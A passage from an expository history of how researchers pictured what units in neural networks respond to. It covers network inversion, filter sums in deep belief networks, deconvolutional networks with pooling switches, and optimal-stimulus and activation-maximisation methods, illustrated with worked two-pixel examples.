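The two-pixel unit shows how such mixtures and oddities arise. If the target output is 2, any pair of pixels that differ by 2 is a solution, so the solutions form two parallel lines, one where the left pixel is brighter and one where the right is. With η at 0.25, each step halves the remaining error, and the search ends in the following places.

| Starting pixels | Output at the start | Where the search ends | Output at the end |
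|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.5, 1.5) | 2 |
| (5, 4) | 1 | (5.5, 3.5) | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |

The unit's response does not depend on average brightness, so the search leaves the average where it started. The starting pixels also determine which of the two lines the search reaches. If they are equally bright, the search has no slope to follow and does not move. Someone who saw only the final pair of pixels could not tell which parts came from the network.

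*Re: Network Inversion* (DeMers, 1992), a reply to Linden's post, generalised this. If a smooth network has n inputs and m outputs, the inputs that give a particular output normally form a finite number of surfaces of n − m dimensions, and gradient methods stay on the surface where they began. For the two-pixel unit, the surfaces have 2 − 1 = 1 dimension, which is why they are lines. For AlexNet, with 154,587 inputs and 1,000 outputs, they would have 153,587 dimensions.

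Alexander Linden and Jörg Kindermann arrived at network inversion independently of Williams and applied it to handwritten digit recognition in work from 1988 and 1989. Because the network's input is an image, inversion produces a picture. In his post, Linden recalls a finding from a 1989 conference paper that inversion readily generates counterexamples, inputs that the network misclassifies, and that these lie very near the boundaries between classes. One would expect a downhill search to stop there, since nothing pushes it further once the network gives the desired output. A person can label these inputs correctly and add them to the training set, which moves the boundary. Inversion was thus useful for finding a network's mistakes, but a picture from just inside the boundary of the class "3" is poor evidence of what the network represents as a typical 3.

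One remedy was to add a penalty such as (λ/2)‖x − r‖² to the error, which pulls the search towards a chosen input r. In *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999) objected that the penalty and the error conflict unless r already gives the desired output. In the two-pixel case, with r = (1, 0) and λ = 0.5, the search settles at (1.4, −0.4), where the output is 1.8 instead of the desired 2. Lu and colleagues found the same conflict in a network with six inputs, two hidden units and one output, where the search failed to converge in 10,000 steps even with a small penalty.

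Their own method makes the desired output a strict condition and then looks for a particular solution, such as the one nearest to r or the one in which a given input is as large or as small as possible. These extremes give the range over which each input can vary while the output stays the same. They called the results of ordinary gradient descent "random inversions" because these depend mainly on the starting point. But their method needs more memory than gradient descent and usually more time, and available software is not guaranteed to solve the problem efficiently.

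### An inverse in closed form

Rossen (1990), in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, avoided the search altogether by undoing each operation in turn. He considered a network with one hidden layer and S-shaped units whose activations lie between −1 and 1. If W is the matrix of weights into the hidden layer, V the matrix of weights into the output layer, and σ the response curve, the network computes y = σ(Vσ(Wx)). The inverse is

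x = W⁺σ⁻¹(V⁺σ⁻¹(y)).

The curve σ always rises, so σ⁻¹ exists. A weight matrix often has no true inverse, so W⁺ and V⁺ are pseudo-inverses, which give one of many possible solutions. For the single filter (1, −1) and a weighted sum of 2, the pseudo-inverse gives the pixels (1, −1). Every other solution adds the same amount to both pixels.

These additions make up the filter's null space, the set of input changes that the weights turn into zero. The pseudo-inverse gives the one solution with no part in the null space. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to calculate it, also yields a list of independent patterns that span the null space, and adding any mixture of these to x leaves the output unchanged. Rossen suggested using this freedom to replace an "unphysical" input with a more suitable one, by minimising a function chosen to suit the application. This separates what the network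 determines from what the user supplies more cleanly than gradient descent does. However, it covers only changes that the first set of weights cancels. As Rossen noted, later layers may discard more, and the inputs they map to the same output need not form a flat space that a list of patterns can describe.

There may also be no solution. The hidden activations V⁺σ⁻¹(y) must all lie between −1 and 1, and for an arbitrary y they may not. If V shrinks some pattern of activations to a tenth of its size, V⁺ magnifies it tenfold, so a small change in the desired output can push the hidden activations out of range. Rossen gave the theory but reported no experiments. Linden doubted that a direct calculation was possible when many inputs share an output, and complained that the method ignored the units' thresholds. DeMers answered the first point by saying that one simply has to select a solution,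 which makes it "a regularization problem, really".

The formula does not work for AlexNet because rectification has no inverse. An activation of zero could have come from any negative number. Gradient descent does not need an inverse, and it could have been used on convolutional networks from 1989, when Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one by back-propagation, also on handwritten digits.

Most of the work that Linden lists from 1990 onwards turned to control problems, such as moving a robot arm, balancing a pole or planning several steps ahead. The input in these problems is an action, and any action that achieves the goal is good enough. It therefore matters little that there are many solutions, but it matters a great deal which one the search returns if the aim is to learn what a unit responds to. The inversions also mostly started from a desired output for the whole network, so they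 did not show what any particular unit in the middle responded to. This was easy to change by starting the backward pass at an inner unit and adjusting the input to raise its activation, which is the basis of activation maximisation.

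## Drawing higher filters as sums of lower ones, 2007–2011

From 2007, researchers drew second- and third-layer units as weighted sums of the filters beneath them. Such a sum can be badly wrong when the layers are non-linear, as with the two-pixel edge detector. It suited their networks better than it would have suited AlexNet, because their networks learned to generate images as well as respond to them, and generated images by adding up filters.

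### Corners in a sparse deep belief network

In their 2007 paper, Lee and colleagues used a deep belief network, a design that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced the year before. It is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, each of which connects a layer of inputs to a layer of hidden units that are either on or off. The same weights work in both directions. Write xᵢ for input i, hⱼ for hidden unit j, wᵢⱼ for the weight between them, bⱼ and cᵢ for the biases, s for an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and σ for a fixed noise level. Then

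upwards: probability that hⱼ is on = s((bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ)/σ²),

downwards: average value of xᵢ = cᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ.

When the model generates a patch from its hidden units, each unit that is on adds its filter to the patch. If three units are on, the average patch is the sum of their three filters and a constant background.

The network learned without labels from 100,000 patches of 14×14 pixels taken from 2,000 photographs. Training made the patches more probable under the model, while a penalty pulled each hidden unit's average activation towards a low target, 2% in the first layer and 5% in the second. Lee and colleagues trained 400 first-layer units, froze them, and then trained 200 second-layer units on their activations.

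The first layer learned Gabor-like edges. Most second-layer weights were close to zero and only a few were strongly positive or negative, so each unit depended mainly on a handful of edges. Lee and colleagues drew each unit as the weighted sum of the first-layer filters, with its most strongly connected filters beside it. Some units combined edges along one line into a longer contour, while others joined edges at an angle to form a corner or junction.

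The downward formula shows why the sum is a reasonable picture of a second-layer unit in this model. If only that unit is on, the average first-layer activations are its weights plus a constant. Passing these down gives the weighted sum of filters plus a background that is the same for every second-layer unit. The sum works less well for negative weights. If an edge inhibits the unit, the sum draws that edge with light and dark reversed, but a first-layer unit can only be on or off, so it can never subtract its filter from a patch.

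Lee and colleagues also tested the network without relying on the pictures, by running it forwards on the pairs of lines that Ito and Komatsu had shown to V2 cells in monkeys. They moved the lines around the patch to find where each second-layer unit responded most. After they excluded units that preferred random blobs, 17% of the rest responded most to angles between 60° and 120°, compared with 22% of the monkey cells. In an otherwise similar network without the sparsity penalty, only 2% of second-layer units preferred these angles, even when the first layer had learned oriented edges.

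For four units, Lee and colleagues printed the full grid of responses next to the weighted sum. Each unit responded most when the lines matched its strongest first-layer filters, so the weighted sum agreed with the measured preference. In a second test with bars, angles, arcs, circles and three-pointed stars, more units preferred acute angles than obtuse ones, and fewer still preferred the stars, as in an earlier study of V2. Like the monkey experiments, both tests rank only drawings chosen in advance. Lee and colleagues cautioned that the match with V2 did not mean the cortex is a sparse Boltzmann machine. They thought it more likely that contours and corners are basic to the statistics of natural images.

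### From patches to faces and cars

A 14×14 patch is large enough to show a corner but hardly large enough for a face. Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, moved to images of about 200×200 pixels by sharing each filter across all positions, as a convolutional network does. They also needed a form of max pooling that works downwards, because ordinary max pooling passes the largest value up but gives no rule for generating the values below it.

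Their rule divides each channel into small blocks, such as 2×2, and allows at most one unit in a block to be on. The pooled unit is on exactly when one of them is. If Iⱼ is the signal that unit j receives from below, then

probability that unit j is on = exp(Iⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(I)), summed over the block,

and the remaining probability goes to the whole block being off. With signals of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the strongest unit is on with a probability of 0.65, and each of the others with 0.09. The same rule works from above, but a signal from a higher layer reaches all four units equally. If the image provides no evidence, each position is equally likely, and the average picture is a blur over the four.

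Trained on photographs of natural scenes, a network with 24 first-layer filters and 100 second-layer filters, each 10×10, again learned edges in the first layer and contours, corners, angles and surface boundaries in the second. For the well-known pictures of objects, Lee and colleagues kept a first layer trained on natural scenes and added a second layer of 40 filters and a third of 24. They trained these two layers on up to 100 photographs of a single category from Caltech-101, a collection covering 101 kinds of object. The photographs were not marked to show where the object or its parts were.

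The picture of a third-layer filter is a weighted sum of second-layer pictures, which are themselves weighted sums of edges. In a network trained on faces, the second-layer pictures showed parts of faces and the third-layer pictures showed larger combinations of those parts, up to whole faces. The same progression appeared for cars, elephants and chairs, although elephants and chairs vary much more in shape and viewpoint.

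Lee and colleagues trained separate networks on faces, motorbikes and cars, then tested how well single features in each network could distinguish its own category from the other two. They scored each feature by the area under its precision–recall curve, which equals 1 if ranking photographs by that feature puts every member of the category ahead of everything else.

| Layer | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
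|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Second | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The higher features were more specific, so the pictures were not just an artefact of the drawing method. A stronger test used one network trained on an unlabelled mixture of faces, cars, motorbikes and aeroplanes, since a network trained only on faces can build little besides faces from its edge features. The mixed network's second layer learned some parts specific to one category and others shared by several, while its third layer was more specific to particular objects. Knowing that a third-layer feature was active left less uncertainty about the category than knowing that a lower-layer feature was active.

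The paper also projected activations, rather than filters, down to pixels. Lee and colleagues blacked out the left half of a face, computed the second layer's activations and projected them into the image. After a single upward pass, the missing half stayed mostly empty. After 20 rounds in which the third layer could also influence the second, some of the missing parts appeared. *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2011), a later version of the paper, called this a proof of concept that might not compete with specialised methods of completing faces. The experiment is also a warning for visualisation, because the filled-in parts came from what the network had learned about faces, not from the photograph.

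### What the sum leaves out, and when it is nearly right

Erhan and colleagues included weighted sums in their 2009 comparison of ways to picture higher units. They objected that the method skips the non-linearities and that nobody had a principled way to decide how many lower filters to include. Keeping only the strongest connections makes a cleaner picture, but it ignores most of the layer and can mislead.

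Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on a vertical edge and weights of 0.1 on fifty nearly identical horizontal edges. A sum of the five strongest connections looks mostly vertical, because the four horizontal edges in it total only 0.4, but a sum of all fifty-one looks mostly horizontal, because the horizontal edges now total 5. A layer with 400 filters for 196 pixels could plausibly contain such near-duplicates. Erhan and colleagues kept 100 filters in their drawings and acknowledged that this number was subjective.

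They also gave the method a partial defence. For a second-layer unit above S-shaped first-layer units, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

Σ vᵢ s′ᵢ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is a first-layer filter, vᵢ its weight to the unit, and s′ᵢ the slope of the curve at that filter's current activation. If the slopes are all about the same, this points in the same direction as Σ vᵢwᵢ. The weighted sum then shows which small change to the image would raise the unit's response fastest.

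The slope of this curve is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 for an activation of 0.5 but only about 0.02 for an activation of 0.98 or 0.02. Erhan and colleagues therefore stated the condition as first-layer units that do not saturate near 0 or 1. However, the slopes only need to be equal. On a blank patch they depend only on the biases, so even a sparse layer whose units all have activations near 0.02 satisfies the condition. When edges appear in the patch, the units that match them move to the steep part of the curve while the others stay near 0.02, and the matching filters can count more than ten times as much as the rest. The sum is therefore a better guide to what starts to excite a higher-layer unit than to what excites it most.

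Erhan and colleagues compared the sums with images from their own method, which searches for an image that excites the unit. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the two kinds of picture shared many features, but the sums seemed to show only parts of the patterns that the search found, and to show them less sharply. They judged this by eye because they had no objective measure of which picture was more faithful.

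### Networks that only run downwards

In 2010, Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks*, made generation the whole purpose of the network. A deconvolutional network has no upward pass that computes activations from an image. It has only filters for building the image, and it must search for activations that make those filters reproduce it. For a greyscale image y, filters fₖ and channels zₖ, one layer minimises

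C(y) = (λ/2) ‖Σₖ fₖ ∗ zₖ − y‖² + Σₖ |zₖ|.

The symbol ∗ stands for placing a copy of the filter at every position, multiplied by the activation there, and adding up the copies. As in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, the cost combines the squared error of the reconstruction with a penalty on activity, here the summed sizes of all the activations. The number λ sets the balance between the two. (The paper also allows other powers of the activations in this penalty.)

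Without the penalty, the problem would have no unique solution. A 100×100 image with nine 7×7 filters has nine channels of 106×106 activations, about ten for every pixel, and many combinations of them produce the same image. For example, suppose a row has two bright neighbouring pixels, (1, 1), and the filters are a pair, (0.71, 0.71), and a single spot, (1, 0), each of norm 1. The row can be built from one pair at strength 1.41 or from two spots at strength 1 each. Both reproduce the pixels exactly, but the penalty is 1.41 for the pair and 2 for the spots, so the solution uses the pair and leaves the spot's activations at zero.

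In an ordinary convolutional layer, the spot filter would respond to these pixels regardless of the pair filter. Here, a filter's activity also depends on how well the other filters account for the same part of the image. A picture of a filter therefore shows exactly what the unit adds to the image when it is active, but not when it will be active. For example, the spot filter's picture is a bright pixel, but the filter is inactive when there are two bright pixels because the pair filter accounts for both.

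To learn the filters, Zeiler and colleagues alternated between finding the activations for fixed filters and improving the filters for fixed activations. They then treated the resulting channels as a new image, trained another layer to reproduce them, and repeated this for each further layer. Because their models had no pooling, the path from known activations down to the image is linear, and the layers can be multiplied out exactly. A third-layer filter becomes a fixed picture 7 + 6 + 6 = 19 pixels wide.

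One three-layer model was trained on photographs of fruit and vegetables and another on city scenes, each with 9, 45 and 150 channels in its successive layers. The first layers of both contained edges, which were mostly vertical and horizontal in the city model but evenly spread across all orientations in the food model. The second layers contained corners, curves, T-junctions and spots with contrasting surrounds, and the third layers contained gratings, blobs, boxes and groups of parallel or converging lines. Some resembled the "tokens" that the vision scientist David Marr had proposed as building blocks between edges and objects.

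The convolutional design mattered for this result. When Zeiler and colleagues applied an existing sparse coding method separately to overlapping patches and added a second layer, that layer learned only larger Gabor-like filters. The code for a patch changed abruptly as the window slid across an edge, so the second layer had no stable arrangement of edges to learn from.

Richer pictures did not bring much better recognition. On Caltech-101, with 30 training images per category, classifiers reached 65.8% accuracy using the first layer, 65.5% using the second, and 66.9% using both. Finding the activations for one 150×150 image was also slow, taking 2.5 seconds in the first layer and 55 seconds in the third.

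### Storing positions in switches

The third-layer pictures showed groups of lines, but nothing as complex as a face or car. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, saw two obstacles. A filter with one fixed picture can represent only one version of a shape, so a model would need a separate filter for every form of a corner or junction. Each layer also reproduced only the layer directly below it, so the connection to the pixels weakened with each higher layer.

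They addressed both by adding max pooling with switches, which record the position of the largest value in each pooling region. Zeiler (2014) reports in *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* that earlier work had already recorded positions for use in reconstruction, but only in single-layer models.

Unpooling uses the switches to put each pooled value back where it came from and fills the other places with zeros. In a simple example with a short row of activations, the pooling regions are two places wide, and pooling keeps the value furthest from zero, including its sign, as in Zeiler and colleagues' version. The first-layer filter is (1, 1), so each activation contributes equally to two neighbouring pixels.

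| Step | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer activations | 1, 4, −3, 2 | 4, 0, 1, −3 |
| Pooled values | 4, −3 | 4, −3 |
| Switches: winning place in each pair | second, first | first, second |
| After unpooling | 0, 4, −3, 0 | 4, 0, 0, −3 |
| Pixels | 0, 4, 1, −3, 0 | 4, 4, 0, −3, −3 |

Both images give the same pooled values, which a second-layer unit with the filter (4, −3) accounts for perfectly with an activation of 1. Projecting that activation down gives a bright and a dark pixel close together for image A, but two wide bars with a gap between them for image B. The two projections differ only because each uses the switches from its own image.

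For a model with l layers, the full path down to the pixels is

ŷ = F₁U₁F₂U₂ … Fₗzₗ.

The operators apply from right to left. Fₗ turns the top layer's activations zₗ into a reconstruction of the pooled values below, the next U unpools them using the switches, the next F applies that layer's filters, and so on until F₁ produces pixels. In the table, F₂ produces the pooled pair, U₁ spreads it over four places, and F₁ turns the result into five pixels.

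The new cost function has the same two terms as in 2010, but it compares ŷ with the image itself at every layer:

C(y) = (λ/2) ‖ŷ − y‖² + Σ |zₗ|.

To find the activations, the procedure projects its current estimates down to pixels and subtracts the image to get the error. It then sends the error back up through the same filters and switches, and adjusts the activations to reduce it. Next it shrinks every activation towards zero, which removes the small ones. Finally it pools and unpools the layer again, which updates the switches. Ten rounds per layer took 1.25 seconds in total for a four-layer model.

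With the switches fixed, every F and U is linear, so each unit has an exact pixel picture, as in the 2010 model, but here the picture holds for only one image. The first pooling step covers 3×3 positions in three neighbouring channels, so each switch has 27 possible settings. A 7×7 filter in the second layer spans 49 pooled values in each pooled channel, which gives 27⁴⁹ combinations, or about 10⁷⁰ possible pictures for a single filter.

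### One unit, many pictures

Zeiler and colleagues trained the four-layer model without labels on 3,060 photographs from Caltech-101, shrunk to 150×150 pixels. For each channel, they found the strongest activation anywhere in the training set and projected it down with the switches from that photograph. The first layer showed edges, the second showed junctions and curves, the third showed complicated arrangements of these, and the fourth showed nearly complete objects. For some channels they printed the 25 strongest activations instead of one, to show part of the range of things that excite a unit. The set for a T-junction channel showed the same junction with its stem at various positions along the bar.

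Projecting the same fourth-layer channel down to image space produced a face when the input was a photograph of a face, and quite different pictures when it was a photograph of a cougar, a sunflower or a schooner. The channel therefore did not store the object's identity. Much of that information came from the switches, of which the first pooling step alone sets 13,520 for an image of 22,500 pixels.

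A sharp, recognisable object in such a picture is therefore weak evidence that the unit detects that object, and better evidence that the activation accounts for that part of the photograph. In a photograph of a face, the second-strongest fourth-layer activation produced the left eye, the mouth and the left shoulder, while the third-strongest produced mainly hair.

The dependence on switches also meant that Zeiler and colleagues could not feed the fourth layer's activations straight into a classifier, because the same activation means different things in different images. Instead, they took the 50 strongest fourth-layer activations, projected each one down to the first layer, and classified the results. This gave 69.8% accuracy on Caltech-101, compared with 67.8% for the first layer's own activations and 71.0% for both together. On the larger Caltech-256, the fourth layer alone did slightly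 worse than the first (30.1% against 31.2%), but the combination again did best (33.2%).

They also tested what the switches contribute by removing parts of them. They projected a layer's 25 strongest activations down in several ways and summed the results. With the original switches, the reconstructions were sharp. When they kept the record of which channel had won but spread each value evenly over its pooling region, as Lee and colleagues' 2009 network does, the pictures blurred. When they put each value at the centre of its region, edges no longer lined up and looked jittery. Recognition fell in both cases, and it fell severely when they also discarded the record of which channel had won, because the values then went to the wrong first-layer filters and deformed the objects. The sharpness therefore comes from the stored positions, and the filters alone allow only a rough reconstruction.

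Switches also lose some information, because each records a whole-number position and an edge may lie between two positions. Zeiler later replaced them with small Gaussian curves with an adjustable centre and width, which could place a value between positions or spread it over several. The resulting reconstructions did not have the jagged errors that switches sometimes cause.

This method worked only on networks trained to reconstruct images, a large practical drawback because the networks that soon led in recognition were trained to assign labels. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus therefore stopped using the deconvolutional network for learning. They kept only its downward path and attached it to a convolutional network already trained to classify photographs.

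## Searching for the image that excites a unit most, 2005–2012

A weighted sum of filters shows which filters feed a unit, but it is not always the image that excites the unit most. One can instead search all possible images for that image, called the optimal stimulus. For a linear unit, the optimal stimulus is the unit's filter, so no search is necessary. From 2005, researchers looked for the optimal stimuli of nonlinear units, first those simple enough to solve with algebra and then those in deep networks, where they had to approach the solution in small steps.

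### A unit that algebra can solve

Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, studied units whose response is a quadratic function of the pixels (their preprint dates from 2005):

g(x) = ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c.

Here x is the list of N pixel values, f is an ordinary filter and c is a constant. H holds a weight for every pair of pixels, and xᵀHx is the sum of the products xᵢxⱼ, each multiplied by its weight. These products let the unit respond to relations between pixels that a single filter cannot capture. For example, squaring the two-pixel edge detector gives (x₁ − x₂)² = x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂², which has no linear term and whose H has 2 on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere.

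Berkes and Wiskott obtained their units through slow feature analysis, which learns functions whose output changes as slowly as possible. The input came from a 16×16 window that moved, rotated and zoomed over photographs, and they compressed each patch from 256 numbers to 50. The resulting units behaved much like the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel could not map with spots of light.

One way to display such a unit is to draw each row of H as an image, which shows how one pixel interacts with all the others. This takes 256 images per unit, and they are hard to interpret. For one unit, the images looked like four-leaf clovers, with one pair of opposite leaves positive and the other negative. This suggests that one orientation excites the unit and the perpendicular one inhibits it.

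A quadratic unit is also equivalent to a small two-layer network that applies several filters, squares the results and adds them up with positive or negative weights. One can draw those filters, but different sets of filters can make up the same unit. For example,

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)².

The left side uses two single-pixel filters and the right side uses an average and an edge, but both give the same response to every image. When Berkes and Wiskott mixed one unit's filters at random in this way, the new filters still showed the preferred orientation but had less structure. The optimal stimulus does not have this ambiguity, because it depends only on the unit's responses.

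To find it, fix the norm of the image at r. At the best image, no small move that preserves the norm can raise the response, so the gradient of g, which is Hx + f, must be a multiple of x itself:

Hx + f = λx, and therefore x = (λI − H)⁻¹f.

I is the identity matrix and λ is a number still to be found. An eigenvector v of H is a pattern that H only rescales, so that Hv = μv, and the factor μ is its eigenvalue. Splitting f into eigenvectors of norm 1 gives

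x = Σ (vᵢ·f)/(λ − μᵢ) vᵢ.

At a maximum, λ is at least the largest eigenvalue, μ₁. As λ rises above μ₁, every term shrinks, so the norm of x falls steadily and equals r at exactly one value of λ. That value lies between μ₁ and μ₁ + ‖f‖/r, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the interval.

Suppose the unit is (x₁ − x₂)² + x₁, which responds to edges of either polarity, but more strongly when the left pixel is the brighter one. Then f is (1, 0), and H has an eigenvalue of 4 for the edge pattern (0.71, −0.71) and an eigenvalue of 0 for equal brightness in both pixels.

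| Norm r | λ | Optimal pixels, divided by r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.56 | (0.98, −0.19), close to the linear filter |
| 1 | 4.72 | (0.81, −0.59) |
| 10 | 4.07 | (0.72, −0.69), close to the edge pattern |

Changing the norm can therefore change the optimal stimulus's shape as well as its contrast. Berkes and Wiskott usually set r to the average norm of the input patches to make the result comparable to typical input. If a unit has no linear term, the optimum is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, whatever the norm, and the same pattern with light and dark reversed excites the unit equally.

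Almost all the optimal stimuli they found looked like Gabor functions, which matched measurements from V1. However, they warned that an optimal stimulus may not represent what usually drives a unit. If few real images resemble it, other stimuli may account for most of the unit's activity, and the optimal stimulus may be an artificial input that puts the unit into an uncommon state. One sign of this is a response far outside the unit's normal range. They considered a description based on the optimal stimulus "at least incomplete", but still very informative in practice.

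### Which changes the optimum tolerates

Berkes and Wiskott also wanted to know the unit's invariances, but defining these strictly, as changes to the image that leave the response unchanged, was of little use. At the optimum, unless there is a tie, any change that preserves the norm lowers the response, so the unit has no invariances there. At almost any other image, it has too many. With 50 input dimensions, an image of fixed norm can vary in 49 independent ways, and 48 of these initially leave the response unchanged, most of them with no simple description. They therefore looked for the directions away from the optimum in which the response falls least.

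Let x⁺ be the optimum and w a pattern of norm 1 perpendicular to it. The path

x(α) = cos α · x⁺ + sin α · rw

leaves the optimum in the direction of w while preserving the norm. The response has zero slope at the start of the path, and its second derivative with respect to distance is

wᵀHw − (x⁺ᵀHx⁺ + fᵀx⁺)/r².

Multiplying the condition Hx⁺ + f = λx⁺ by x⁺ shows that the fraction equals λ, so the second derivative is wᵀHw − λ. Since λ is the same for every direction, the response falls least where wᵀHw is largest. The eigenvectors of H, restricted to patterns perpendicular to x⁺ and sorted from largest eigenvalue to smallest, rank the directions from the one that reduces the response least to the one that reduces it most.

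For the unit with the clover-shaped rows, the two largest eigenvalues were 6.56 and 6.54, which belong to two Gabor patterns a quarter of a wave apart. The next eigenvalue was 4.72. Ignoring the unit's small linear term, the second derivative is −0.02 for a shift from one Gabor pattern towards the other and −1.84 for the next direction. At α = 90°, where the first pattern has turned completely into the second, the response was still 99.6% of the maximum. The unit was less tolerant of a change in orientation, which brought the response below 80% at 55°. Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, give a linear unit as a baseline. Its response falls with the cosine of the angle in every direction, so it would reach 80% at 37°.

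Berkes and Wiskott showed each invariance as a short film that moved away from the optimum until the response fell below 80% or the angle reached 90°. The films were easier to interpret than pictures of the directions. One direction looked unstructured on its own but bent the stripes of the optimal Gabor pattern into a curve when added to it. Other films showed changes in position, size and stripe width. A project page at Ruhr University Bochum shows five invariances for a single unit: phase, rotation, shift, curvature and size.

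Any unit has some directions in which its response falls least, even if it has learned nothing useful. To allow for this, Berkes and Wiskott generated random quadratic units whose output had the same mean and variance on the training images, and collected 50,000 second derivatives from them. Compared with these random units, 28% of the learned units' invariances were significant, and 46 of the 50 units they analysed had at least three significant invariances. Invariance to a shift of phase was significant in every unit.

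### Activation maximisation by gradient ascent

A unit deep in a network has no single matrix H that describes its response to all images. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues therefore looked for the optimum by gradient ascent. If h(x) is the unit's activation, the aim is to find

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

which means the image of norm ρ with the highest activation. The procedure has five steps:

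1. Set every pixel to a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Run the network forwards, then calculate the gradient of h with respect to the pixels by back-propagation, as the network inversions of the 1980s did.
3. Move the pixels a small step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises.

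Erhan and colleagues defined h as the unit's weighted sum before the S-shaped response curve is applied. The curve always rises, so the same image maximises both the sum and the unit's final output. But the curve is almost flat where the output is near 0 or 1, so a search using the output would slow down there.

The two-pixel edge detector, |x₁ − x₂|, shows the effect of the rescaling. Starting from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.5, the pixels move to (0.95, −0.32), then to (0.87, −0.49) and (0.81, −0.59), and approach (0.71, −0.71). The response rises from 1 towards 1.41. Network inversion from the same start ended at (1.5, −0.5) because that method did not change the average brightness. With rescaling, the average fades to zero because it takes up part of the fixed norm without raising the response. The final image therefore retains less of the starting image.

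The polarity still depends on the starting point, because a search from (0, 1) leads to (−0.71, 0.71). Where searches end in different places, Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or displaying them all. For the two-pixel unit, only displaying them all would show both polarities, because averaging would give a blank image.

### Nine starts on digits and small patches

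Erhan and colleagues tested the method on deep belief networks and stacks of denoising autoencoders, all with three hidden layers. In a stack of denoising autoencoders, each layer learns to reconstruct its input from a damaged copy. Neither kind of network was convolutional, so every unit in the first hidden layer received the whole image. They trained one set of networks on 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels, and another on 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12×12 pixels. They trained without labels but found similar results when they added labels later.

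For each unit, they ran the search from nine random starts and kept the image with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were similar. This surprised them, because the response of a third-layer unit is a complicated function that could have many peaks. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or these units tended to have a single main peak.

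The agreement makes it unlikely that most units had two optima that were equally easy to reach. For the two-pixel unit, nine random starts would all reach the same polarity only once in 256 trials. The agreement is weaker evidence against rarer optima. If an optimum attracts a tenth of all starts, nine starts will miss it 39% of the time. The starts also resembled each other because all their pixels were positive. Two such random starts the size of a digit image are typically about 41° apart, while random directions in the same 784-dimensional space are almost always close to 90° apart.

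The digit networks' third-layer pictures were complex, and some looked like incomplete digits. In the networks trained on natural patches, the autoencoder's second and third layers contained corner detectors, and the deep belief network's second layer contained gratings. To check whether each picture was specific to its unit, Erhan and colleagues fed it back into the network and recorded the other units' activations, adjusting for units that respond to many things. Each picture mostly excited the unit it came from. This test rules out a generic pattern that excites every unit, but it does not show that each unit responds more strongly to its picture than to ordinary images.

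The first-layer filters of the deep belief network trained on natural patches did not have the Gabor form that practitioners expect, although they had the lowest reconstruction error. Someone who looked only at the first layer might have rejected the network. But the optimised images for its second layer included both Gabor-like patterns and gratings, and Erhan and colleagues judged that the network as a whole was learning something interesting.

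### An exciting image or a typical one

A deep belief network can also generate images, which gave Erhan and colleagues another way to picture a unit. They held the unit on, let the top two layers update each other repeatedly, and passed the result down to pixels every 100 rounds. Bayes' rule shows how the resulting samples should differ from an optimised image:

p(image | unit on) = p(unit on | image) × p(image) / p(unit on).

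Sampling draws images from the distribution on the left side, so it favours images that are common as well as exciting. Activation maximisation increases only the first factor on the right and ignores p(image), which measures how common the image is. It can therefore produce the atypical optima that Berkes and Wiskott warned about. Later methods add p(image) through an image prior.

If nearly all the images that go with an active unit look alike, sampling and optimisation should produce the same picture, but in practice they differed. With digits, each unit's samples looked like whole digits of one or two kinds, and their average looked like one digit or two overlaid digits. The optimised images looked more like parts of digits. Erhan and colleagues thought these might describe the unit more accurately, since other units also contribute to a sample. A viewer still has to work out what the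 samples have in common, or guess which real images would contain the optimised pattern.

The optimised images also overlapped with weighted sums of the lower filters, which gives Lee and colleagues' earlier drawings of corners some support.

With 12×12-pixel patches, searches from different starting points had reached the same optimum, but with 20×20-pixel patches they no longer did. The samples for a unit also fell into so many groups that their average was meaningless. Erhan and colleagues attributed this to the greater complexity of larger patches and doubted that a simple picture of a unit in a higher layer would exist for large images. They hoped that convolutional networks would make such pictures possible again.

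### Invariances in a tiled convolutional network

*Tiled convolutional neural networks* (Le, Ngiam and colleagues, 2010) relaxed the rule that all units in a channel share one filter. In this network, only units k steps apart share weights, so neighbouring units can have different filters. With k = 1, this is an ordinary convolutional network. Each pooling unit takes the square root of the summed squares of a 3×3 block of responses. In an ordinary network, such a block contains nine shifted copies of one filter, so pooling can only make the unit tolerant of shifts. If the filters in the block differ in orientation or size, the unit can also learn to tolerate rotation and changes of scale.

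To see whether it did, they adapted Berkes and Wiskott's method. They searched numerically for each unit's optimal stimulus, then calculated the Hessian there. The Hessian is the table of the response's second derivatives for every pair of pixels, and for a quadratic unit it is H itself. Near the optimum, a quadratic function with this Hessian approximates the unit, so the invariances can be found as before. Stanford's companion page, *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes the method.

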